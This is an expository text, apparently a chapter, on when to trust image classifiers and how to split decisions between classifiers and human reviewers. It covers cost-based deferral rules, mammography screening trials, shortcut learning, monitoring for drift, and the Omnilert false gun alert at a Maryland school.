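Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Human-AI teams did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone ($g = -0.23$). Whether an experiment included explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers pay less attention to these features.

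This conclusion may go too far. The analysis compared experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The benefits of explanations in some experiments could have offset the harm in others. The analysis found no general benefit, but it doesn't rule out that some kinds of explanation help.

Who was more accurate alone made a much larger difference. If people were, the team beat both ($g = 0.46$). If the AI was, the team did worse than the AI ($g = -0.54$). One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks, and in some conditions told participants how accurate the AI was on each type of case:

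| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits the argument about checking, because someone who knows the subject can judge an explanation more easily. It also fits the income experiment, where people were less accurate than the model and calibrated confidence did not help them.

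A follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. The agents extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g = -0.35$), but only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone ($p = 0.002$).

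We can conclude little about heat maps from that finding, because the experiments used generative AI instead of image classifiers. The researchers describe it as exploratory, and their checks of the agents' work covered only 30 papers at each step. The finding also does not settle the dispute over over-reliance, because people can do better than they would alone by accepting more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Person C gained ten points over working alone by accepting every answer from the classifier, including all its errors.

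## When should the classifier answer, and when should a person decide?

In most of the experiments with users, a person looked at every image and the classifier only gave advice. A hospital can instead let the classifier decide some images alone and have a person decide the rest. The best division depends on how much harm errors do, how much work reviews take, and how often the classifier and the person are each wrong about the images in question. In breast screening, a randomised trial found that using a network's scores can cut radiologists' readings by almost half without lowering the number of cancers they find. But every examination in that trial was still read by at least one radiologist, so it did not test a classifier that decides alone.

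### The cost rule

The rule for deciding which inputs a classifier should leave to a person comes from early work on pattern recognition. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) assigned losses to a machine's decisions about printed characters and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected loss. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for rejecting doubtful inputs and the tradeoff between errors and rejections under that rule.

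Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier's label is right, $C_e$ the cost of an error, $C_r$ the cost of a review and $e$ the reviewer's error rate. Answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_e$, and a review has an expected cost of $C_r + e\,C_e$. The classifier should answer when the first is smaller, which means when

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e} - e$$

If an error costs 100, a review costs 5 and the reviewer is always right, the threshold is 0.95. If the reviewer errs 3 per cent of the time, the expected cost of a review rises to 8 and the threshold falls to 0.92.

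The rule needs two thresholds when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a missed cancer costs 1,000, a false alarm 50 and a review by a perfect reviewer 5. If $q$ is the probability of cancer, answering "healthy" has an expected cost of $1{,}000q$, which is less than the cost of a review only when $q$ is below 0.005. Answering "cancer" has an expected cost of $50(1-q)$, which is less than the cost of a review only when $q$ is above 0.9. The reviewer should get every scan in between. A scan with a 2 per cent chance of cancer therefore goes to a person, even though the classifier is 98 per cent confident that the patient is healthy.

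### How the threshold sets the workload

Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 1,000 images a day. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.99, 200 get 0.94, 100 get 0.90 and 100 get 0.70. With the costs of 100 and 5 and a reviewer who errs 3 per cent of the time, the results are:

| Threshold | Images reviewed | Classifier's errors | Reviewer's errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (classifier decides all) | 0 | 58 | 0 | 5,800 |
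| 0.80 | 100 | 28 | 3 | 3,600 |
| 0.92 | 200 | 18 | 6 | 3,400 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 6 | 12 | 3,800 |
| Person decides all | 1,000 | 0 | 30 | 8,000 |

Moving the threshold from 0.92 to 0.95 prevents six errors but doubles the number of reviews. In an eight-hour day, one reviewer would have 72 seconds per image instead of 144. (A risk-coverage curve shows only part of this trade-off, because it leaves out the reviewer's errors and time.)

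If the clinic has time for only 100 reviews, it has to choose the threshold that sends 100 images to review. Chow's 1957 paper also covers this case, where the goal is to make as few errors as possible at a given rejection rate. The clinic then needs a score that ranks the images well, but the score doesn't have to be calibrated.

### What overconfidence does to the rule

The cost rule works only if the confidence scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose only 88 per cent of the 600 labels with a confidence of 0.99 are right. Letting the classifier answer those images then costs 12 each on average, while reviewing them would cost 8, but the rule still lets the classifier answer them all. It makes 72 errors in this group instead of the expected six. An underconfident classifier instead sends people images that it could have handled more cheaply.

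*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For example, if a bird classifier is overconfident only about sparrows, a higher threshold for "sparrow" would send doubtful sparrow predictions to the reviewer without sending more finch predictions. A developer needs enough labelled images of each class to set these thresholds. Without them, it is safer to recalibrate the scores and check the accuracy just above the threshold, where a small error in the probabilities is most likely to change the decision.

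### Learning to defer

A single error rate for the reviewer is also a simplification. Learning to defer replaces it with an estimate of how likely the person is to be wrong about each image, $e(x)$. The system sends image $x$ to the person when

$$C_r + e(x)\,C_e < (1-p(x))\,C_e$$

Suppose the classifier has a confidence of 0.85 on each of two photographs, so letting it answer has an expected cost of 15 for each. An expert is wrong about 2 per cent of photographs like the first and 20 per cent of those like the second. The expected cost of review is 7 for the first and 25 for the second, so only the first should go to the expert. A fixed confidence threshold would treat both the same.

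To learn this rule, the developer needs past images with both the true label and the person's answer. Some methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) points out that joint training is often impossible in medicine, where regulation or intellectual property may prevent a hospital from changing the diagnostic model.

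### Two thresholds for mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system with two fixed thresholds on about 1.2 million past mammography examinations from eight German screening sites. A CNN gave each examination a score between 0 and 1. The system cleared examinations that scored below the lower threshold as normal and triggered a "safety net" warning of cancer for those above the upper threshold. A radiologist decided the rest.

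The researchers set the thresholds on validation images. In the main version, 97 per cent of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98 per cent of normal examinations scored below the upper one. These results come from two sites that had supplied no training images. Sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy women not flagged.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal examinations cleared by the CNN |
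|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| CNN alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, thresholds at 99% and 97% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The CNN was less accurate than the radiologist overall, yet the main combination beat both. This was possible because the CNN decided only the examinations with extreme scores, where it made fewer mistakes. The last two rows show that a screening programme can set the thresholds either to catch more cancers or to save more work.

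The study was retrospective, and its simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every clearance and every warning. The study included only cancers that screening had found, so it could not count those that both of the original readers had missed. The comparison was with one radiologist, although German screening uses two. Vara, the company that funded the study and employed several of its authors, also took part in analysing the data.

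### CoDoC: learning when the clinician is better

Dvijotham and colleagues' system, CoDoC, learns a deferral rule without changing the diagnostic model. For each past case, it needs only the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate how the scores are distributed among patients with and without the disease, and how often clinicians are right at each score. Smooth the estimates, because there may be few patients with the disease.
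2. Choose a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, which leaves $1-\lambda$ for specificity.
3. At each score, calculate how much the weighted total would gain if the clinician decided instead of the model.
4. Defer wherever the gain is positive.

The gain at score $z$ can be written as

$$A(z) = \lambda f_1(z)\,[h_1(z) - a_1(z)] + (1-\lambda) f_0(z)\,[h_0(z) - a_0(z)]$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the shares of diseased and healthy patients with that score, and $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the shares of those patients that clinicians classify correctly. If the model answers "disease" at that score, $a_1$ is 1 and $a_0$ is 0. If it answers "healthy", the values are reversed.

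Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and clinicians recognise 70 per cent of diseased patients and 90 per cent of healthy ones. One range of scores, where the model answers "healthy", contains 4 per cent of all diseased patients and 2 per cent of all healthy ones. The gain from deferring is $0.5 \times 0.04 \times 0.7 - 0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.013$, so the system defers. A lower range contains 0.1 per cent of the diseased patients and 30 per cent of the healthy ones. The gain there is about −0.015, so the system keeps the model's answer.

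CoDoC still uses only the classifier's score. It can learn that clinicians do better in a certain score range, but it can't distinguish between two images with the same score, which the full version of learning to defer could do. With large sets of past cases, CoDoC and a simple search for the best thresholds gave nearly identical results. CoDoC did better than the search on a US dataset that had only 26 cancers for fitting the rule.

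In the UK, two readers normally assess each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. On past examinations of 25,856 British women, the results were:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The version that favoured specificity needed 0.7 human readings per woman instead of 2.1. The paper's abstract claims 25 per cent fewer false positives than double reading, but the specificities in the table imply about 20 per cent.

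The version that favoured sensitivity would have found about 14 more of the 414 cancers. Its specificity was one percentage point lower than the two readers', which counts as "non-inferior" under the paper's five-point margin. For every 2,000 women screened, it would find roughly one more cancer and raise about 20 more false alarms.

Sensitivity is much lower here than in the German study, mainly because the British data include every cancer confirmed within 39 months of the scan, even those that screening missed. The percentages from the two studies are not comparable. The British study was also retrospective, so its clinicians had made their decisions years earlier, without knowing which cases a computer would have sent them.

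### When deferral cannot help

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Bangladesh. For three systems, deferring some cases to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. This required radiologists to read the X-rays of one in every three or four patients.

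Deferral brought no significant gain for the other two systems. To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it directly to the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even then, it hardly improved on these two systems, which were much more accurate than the radiologists. A clinic can run the same check on its own records before paying for reviews.

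### The MASAI trial

In MASAI, a prospective randomised trial in southwest Sweden, researchers set up the procedure first and then followed what happened. They assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by an AI system called Transpara. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For AI-supported reading, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations with scores of 8 or more.

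*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
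| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found significantly more cancers. The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just within the 20 per cent increase that the researchers had decided to tolerate. A large increase in missed cancers is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not establish a decrease.

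MASAI is much stronger evidence than the simulations because radiologists worked with the system in real screening. However, it tested whether software can choose which examinations need a second reader, not the German simulation's approach of letting a network clear mammograms that nobody reads. The radiologists also saw the scores and the marked areas, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed to the gain.

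Other prospective studies support the same conclusion. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German study of 463,094 women in routine screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI and AI alone each detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. But that review advises against combining these trials into one estimate, because they tested different uses of the software.

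### A risk score is not confidence in a label

The manufacturer calibrated the Transpara scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of examinations. This is not the usual sense of "calibrated", because the score gives an examination's rank rather than the probability of cancer. A score of 10 therefore does not mean that the network is sure the woman has cancer.

In MASAI, 3,800 examinations in the AI group had a score of 10. Screening found 338 cancers in the whole group, so even if all of them had a score of 10, fewer than 9 per cent of the women with that score had a detected cancer. "Healthy" was still the best single label for most of these women. A second reading made sense because missing a cancer is so harmful, which is also why the cost rule sent a scan with a 2 per cent chance of cancer to a person. The 655 examinations with the highest scores were flagged, and radiologists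 were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them.

A ranking also depends on the software and the population. In MASAI, the top score covered 7.2 per cent of examinations instead of the planned 10 per cent, so there were fewer second readings than expected. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in Norwegian data, an older version of a commercial system gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of cancers detected at screening and a newer one to 93.5 per cent. A clinic that updates its software should therefore recheck its threshold.

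Some scores instead predict a future outcome. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a British study of Mirai, a network that estimates a woman's risk of an interval cancer from a mammogram on which radiologists found nothing. A high score could be a reason to invite the woman back sooner, but it does not cast doubt on the label "no cancer found".

### Declining a poor photograph

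A system can also withhold an answer when the image quality is poor. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis, and the operator can take new ones. If these are no better, an eye specialist needs to examine the patient. The NIST report recommends the same response for its blurred bird.

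Refusals make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The system declines 50 patients, 15 of whom have the disease, and detects 77 of the remaining 85 cases. Its sensitivity among the patients it accepts is 91 per cent. But if none of the declined patients go to a specialist, the programme finds only 77 per cent of the cases. Cataracts and other eye conditions that cloud the view can make photographs worse, so the declined patients may be less healthy than average.

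### Does a person rescue the hard cases?

The cost rule assumes that the reviewer does well on the images the classifier passes to her. A reviewer with an overall error rate of 3 per cent may do much worse on these. If she errs on 0.5 per cent of 800 easy images and 13 per cent of 200 hard ones, her overall error rate is still 3 per cent, but reviewing a hard image costs 18 instead of 8, and the threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.82. In the earlier example, the classifier should then decide the images with a confidence of 0.90 itself instead of passing them to her.

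Three studies give good reason to expect this pattern. In the experiment on predicting incomes, the same cases tended to be difficult for both people and the model. In the study of knee X-rays, the expert panel could not settle on a diagnosis for 23 of 50 images. In the Norwegian cancer study, both software versions gave the top score to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers, which screening had missed. Some of the others may not have been visible yet, in which case neither a better threshold nor a more careful reader would have found them.

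But people and networks do not make all the same mistakes. CoDoC beat both the model and the readers on the British data, which it could not have done if the model and the readers had always failed on the same women. It also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the model performed worse, although it had no information about age.

People who check a good classifier also struggle to stay attentive, because they seldom find an error. Leibig and colleagues suggest that the radiologist would see a prefilled normal report for each examination the CNN clears. Suppose 600 of 100,000 women have a cancer visible on the scan, and the CNN clears 63,000 women but misses 3 per cent of the cancers. The cleared group then contains 18 cancers, or one in 3,500 examinations. Few people could check thousands of correct reports with the same care as the first, especially under time pressure, so a radiologist's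 signature on a prefilled report is a weak safeguard.

Referral may have the opposite effect on the examinations that the radiologist still reads in full. If these make up 37 per cent of the total and contain 97 per cent of the cancers, cancer is about 2.6 times as common among them as in ordinary screening. This may make her more alert, but she also loses the easy cases that gave her a rest. Neither retrospective study could measure these effects, because the radiologists had read the scans in the usual mix of cases.

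MASAI's designers displayed the risk score so that radiologists would look harder for cancer in high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. Leibig and colleagues instead hid the CNN's opinion on referred scans so that it could not mislead the radiologist. MASAI's results show that a system that displays the score can work well, but no comparison of the two designs shows which is better.

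Referral is most likely to help when the person has information that the classifier lacks. In MASAI's AI group, radiologists recalled 169 women, 15 per cent of all recalls, because of symptoms the women had reported. Clinics can also get new information by giving a recalled woman more scans or a biopsy, or by retaking a blurred retinal photograph. If the reviewer gets only the same image and less time to look at it, the clinic should first measure the reviewer's accuracy on a sample of referred cases and use that figure in the cost rule.

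## What must hold before a classifier's answers deserve trust?

The rules for dividing work between a classifier and a reviewer rely on error rates from past cases. Those rates help predict whether the next answer is right only if the classifier was right for reasons that still apply and its record holds for the kind of image at hand. A well-calibrated confidence score ensures neither, because calibration compares scores with how often the answers are right and doesn't measure how the network reached them. What people do with an answer also matters. In October 2025, police detained four students at gunpoint outside a Maryland high school over a false gun alert that safety officials had already cancelled.

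### Warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust always concerns a particular commitment, which they call a contract. For example, a maker of grain-sorting software might commit to finding at least 90 per cent of the infected kernels on a certain sorting line. The software is trustworthy for that contract if it can meet the target. An inspector trusts the software if she believes it can do so and accepts the risk that it won't. Her trust is warranted if it results from the software's trustworthiness.

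Suppose the maker secretly made the software worse at finding infected kernels. If the inspector re-examines 50 kernels every week, she will notice and trust the software less. But if she trusts it because of its polished display, her trust will stay the same, so it was unwarranted even while the software worked well. Trust based on heat maps can be unwarranted for the same reason. Someone who trusted a network because of the guided backpropagation maps that barely changed in the original sanity checks would have kept trusting it even after it lost everything it had learned.

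*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) arranges the possibilities in a grid:

| | System can keep the contract | System cannot keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts it | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| Person distrusts it | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

The paper concedes that this model may be oversimplified. The grid also leaves out what causes the trust. The inspector who trusts the software because she likes the display belongs in the top left cell as long as the software works, even though her trust is unwarranted under the definition.

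In an older account from automation research, *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) ask whether trust matches what a system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people rely on automation where its assumptions fail, and too little leads to disuse, in which they reject automation that would have helped. On this view, someone who expects a classifier to be right 90 per cent of the time has well-matched trust if it is. Jacovi and colleagues would also ask where the expectation came from. If she read it in a brochure and would go on believing it after accuracy fell to 70 per cent, her trust matches the classifier's accuracy only by luck.

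Lee and See also ask how closely trust follows differences in capability, and whether people trust particular functions at particular times or the system as a whole. Both questions matter for image classifiers, whose accuracy can differ between kinds of image and change from one month to the next.

### Trusting a system and trusting one answer

A hospital deciding whether to buy a classifier needs to know how it performs across many images. It might require a sensitivity of at least 85 per cent on its own mammograms, which it can test on past cases with known diagnoses. A radiologist reading the classifier's output wants to know whether a particular patient has cancer. If the classifier was 95 per cent accurate in testing, she cannot tell from that figure which answers are wrong, so she needs a measure that varies from image to image, such as a confidence score.

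Tests of the whole system show whether a classifier's confidence scores can be read as probabilities. If they can, about 90 per cent of the answers scored at 0.9 will be correct, and a single wrong answer doesn't disprove this. A radiologist has little reason to read 0.9 as a probability if nobody has tested the classifier on images like hers.

### Right for the wrong reason

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested CNNs trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from the other two sources. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays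 from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Because pneumonia rates differed between NIH and Mount Sinai, the network could use a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training images but has nothing to do with the disease. Another CNN could tell NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays apart more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUROC of about 0.86 for pneumonia, without using any information about the lungs.

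The researchers tested whether this explained the drop by selecting images so that both sources had the same pneumonia rate. The network then did about as well in Indiana as it had on images from those two sources. When they made the rate ten times higher at one source than at the other, the network did better on images from the two sources but not on those from Indiana.

Held-out images from the same hospitals cannot reveal such a shortcut, because a random split preserves it. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000 with 10 cases. A developer randomly sets aside a fifth of each for testing, which will include about 60 cases from A and 2 from B. A network that recognises only the hospital, and gives pneumonia a probability of 0.30 at A and 0.01 at B, would pass a calibration test because its probabilities almost exactly match the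 rates in the held-out images. At a third hospital with A's type of scanner but a pneumonia rate of 10 per cent, it would still give every patient a probability of 0.30, and testing it on more images from A and B would not expose this error.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found the same fault in networks for detecting COVID-19. Researchers had often taken X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the label. The networks' AUROC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources, but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other sources.

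Heat maps gave some warning in both studies. For the network that identified hospitals, the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But Zech and colleagues had normalised the individual maps to show only the strongest regions. When they averaged maps over many images, they found that many other parts of the picture also helped identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have removed the shortcut.

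The COVID-19 heat maps highlighted text markers and image edges, but also the lungs. Highlighted lungs are ambiguous, since the network might be responding to an infection or to the contrast that a particular scanner gives to lung tissue. DeGrave and colleagues therefore used generative networks to alter X-rays until they resembled the other class, which showed what kind of change mattered. They also swapped markers between images to see whether the output changed. Although a highlighted marker is a good reason to distrust a network, highlighted lungs are much weaker evidence in its favour, and testing the network at another hospital provides better evidence.

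### Groups that the average hides

A network can also work well for most patients but badly for a subgroup that nobody has labelled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines a CNN for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain may not have been diagnosed yet, in which case the network did worst on the patients for whom a hospital would most need it.

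This study measured ranking. A stated probability can also hide differences between groups. The prediction sets for photographs of people at work came close to their 90 per cent target overall, but not in every age group.

Developers can check calibration separately in each group if they have enough images. At 90 per cent accuracy, the 95 per cent margin of error is about two percentage points for a group of 1,000 images and about eight for a group of 50. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated in every group from a large collection chosen beforehand, including overlapping groups such as women, people over 70 and women over 70. The standard can cover only groups that the developer can define from the available data. In the pneumothorax collection, no hospital record showed which patients had a drain,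 so someone had to label the X-rays by eye.

### Monitoring without fresh labels

A classifier that passed all these tests can still get worse when a scanner, a population or a disease changes. True labels may arrive months later, but staff can check several signs immediately: the brightness and resolution of the images, the share of images that get each label, the distribution of confidence scores, and the share of images sent to a reviewer. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, staff could have seen before any diagnoses came in that fewer examinations than planned received the top risk score.

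Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) start with labelled validation images. If the classifier gets 92 per cent of them right, they choose a confidence threshold that 92 per cent of the images exceed, say 0.60. If 85 per cent of next month's images exceed 0.60, the estimated accuracy on those images is 85 per cent.

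The estimate assumes that confidence falls along with accuracy, but under distribution shift it often doesn't. The network that recognised only hospitals would produce the same scores at a third hospital, giving no warning of a problem. Garg and colleagues show that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images without some assumption about how the data have changed. Scores can therefore stay stable while accuracy drops sharply, and a change in scores may have a harmless cause, such as a season with more finches.

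The remedy is to label a small random sample of images at regular intervals. The sample has to include images on which the classifier was confident, since nobody would otherwise check those. In a system that raises alarms, people look at every alarm and soon know which were false, but nobody looks at the images that caused no alarm. For example, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 claims that Omnilert's gun-detection software did not detect the gunman's weapon. A school spokesman said that the gunman wasn't close enough to the camera.

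### A false gun alarm in Baltimore County

The same company's software made the opposite error nine months later. Omnilert's program searches video from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that alerts above a set threshold go to the company's monitoring staff and then to school security, with video and enlarged images of the suspected weapon. In Baltimore County, school safety officials then either validate the alert and call the police or cancel it. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations only for their information.

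On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
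| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrived |

The alert carried a confidence of 90 per cent, according to the students' legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. No court has ruled on the complaint, and it does not establish what the number measured. If the number was meant as the probability of a gun, the district's record gives reason to doubt it. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, as The Baltimore Banner reported. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the lawsuit cites the same report for a false-positive rate above 99 per cent. The two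 figures are not quite equivalent, because the software could correctly flag a real gun on an officer's belt when no police response is needed.

Suppose, though, that every other real gun does need one. Then, leaving aside officers' guns, fewer than 10 of every 1,000 alerts show a gun, so scores of 90 per cent can be accurate only if at most 11 of those alerts receive them. Checking this would require the scores and outcomes of all the alerts.

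A rare target can produce such a mismatch even in a detector calibrated in the laboratory. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If half the training pictures showed guns, those odds come entirely from what the image looks like. If only one in 1,000 suspicious objects at a school is a gun, the same image has odds of $9 \times 1/999$, or a probability of just under 1 per cent. A lawyer for the students said in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the county gets 12 false positives a day. Across 7,000 cameras, that would be only one false alarm per camera every 19 months, but the people who review the alarms would still face a steady stream of them.

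Accounts also differ on what set off the alert. A company spokesman said the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. Omnilert declined to share the image, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County schools to retrain staff after AI gun-detection system flub*. Allen, who said police had shown it to him, thought it looked like a bag of chips.

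Omnilert's reviewers passed the alert on within seconds. The company told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). The three local officials recognised the mistake within about two minutes. The second human check caught the error that the first had missed, which is a reasonable argument for having more than one.

The cancellation did not stop the response. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the link in her text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on the student's hand could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message, and the principal said she noticed it only after speaking to the police. The picture was meant to help her check the alert, but it distracted her from the message that others had already done so.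 According to the complaint, she sent the school's police officer a screenshot, which could not update to show a change in the alert's status, and he forwarded it. The complaint also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

Omnilert said that its system had operated as designed, and the superintendent agreed. That claim is defensible if the contract was "send anything that might be a gun to a person". Omnilert later called a missed gun the worst possible outcome, which under the cost rule for deferral justifies a low threshold and many false alarms. But students and parents relied on a different commitment, that armed police would not act on an alert that reviewers had rejected. The software could not ensure this alone, and the procedure around it failed to do so. The inspector general couldn't verify that staff had been trained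 as claimed, because nobody supplied attendance records.

Its report recommended that the district review how many people get alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, goes further on its *Omnilert* page. It asks that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers, that police know when a call began with an AI alert, and that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. These measures address the failure to get the cancellation to the officers. A better-calibrated score might have led Omnilert's staff to stop the alert, but it would not have fixed that failure.

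The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, a conclusion that Allen's family disputes. According to the Banner, the reason is that the software considers a moving object and not a person's race or gender. That alone isn't enough, since the pneumothorax network wasn't told who had a chest drain either. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students would give better evidence.

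### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses in areas such as education and policing. Three articles bear on trust in an answer:

- **Article 13** requires instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the measures used, and known circumstances that could affect its performance. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for specific groups of people.
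- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on it, interpret its output, and disregard or override it.
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and has the provider declare the accuracy in the instructions.

The EU has postponed these duties through amendments that entered into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act itself and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The Act as adopted in 2024 places many medical devices in the second group.

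The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. It recommends that medical device makers report performance overall and in relevant subgroups, describe known limitations in the labelling, and plan how to monitor performance after sale. Under separate guidance, they can seek approval in advance for planned software updates. FDA guidance is advice on how to meet the law and does not itself bind manufacturers.

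Neither the three articles nor the FDA draft generally requires a confidence score for every image. Article 13 requires information that helps users interpret the output. A provider could supply a score for that purpose, but the Act does not require one or set a standard for its calibration. A manufacturer could therefore declare an accuracy of 95 per cent for a device that gives a doctor only a label. If the device does show a score, the doctor cannot tell from the declared accuracy whether answers scored 0.9 are correct 90 per cent of the time.
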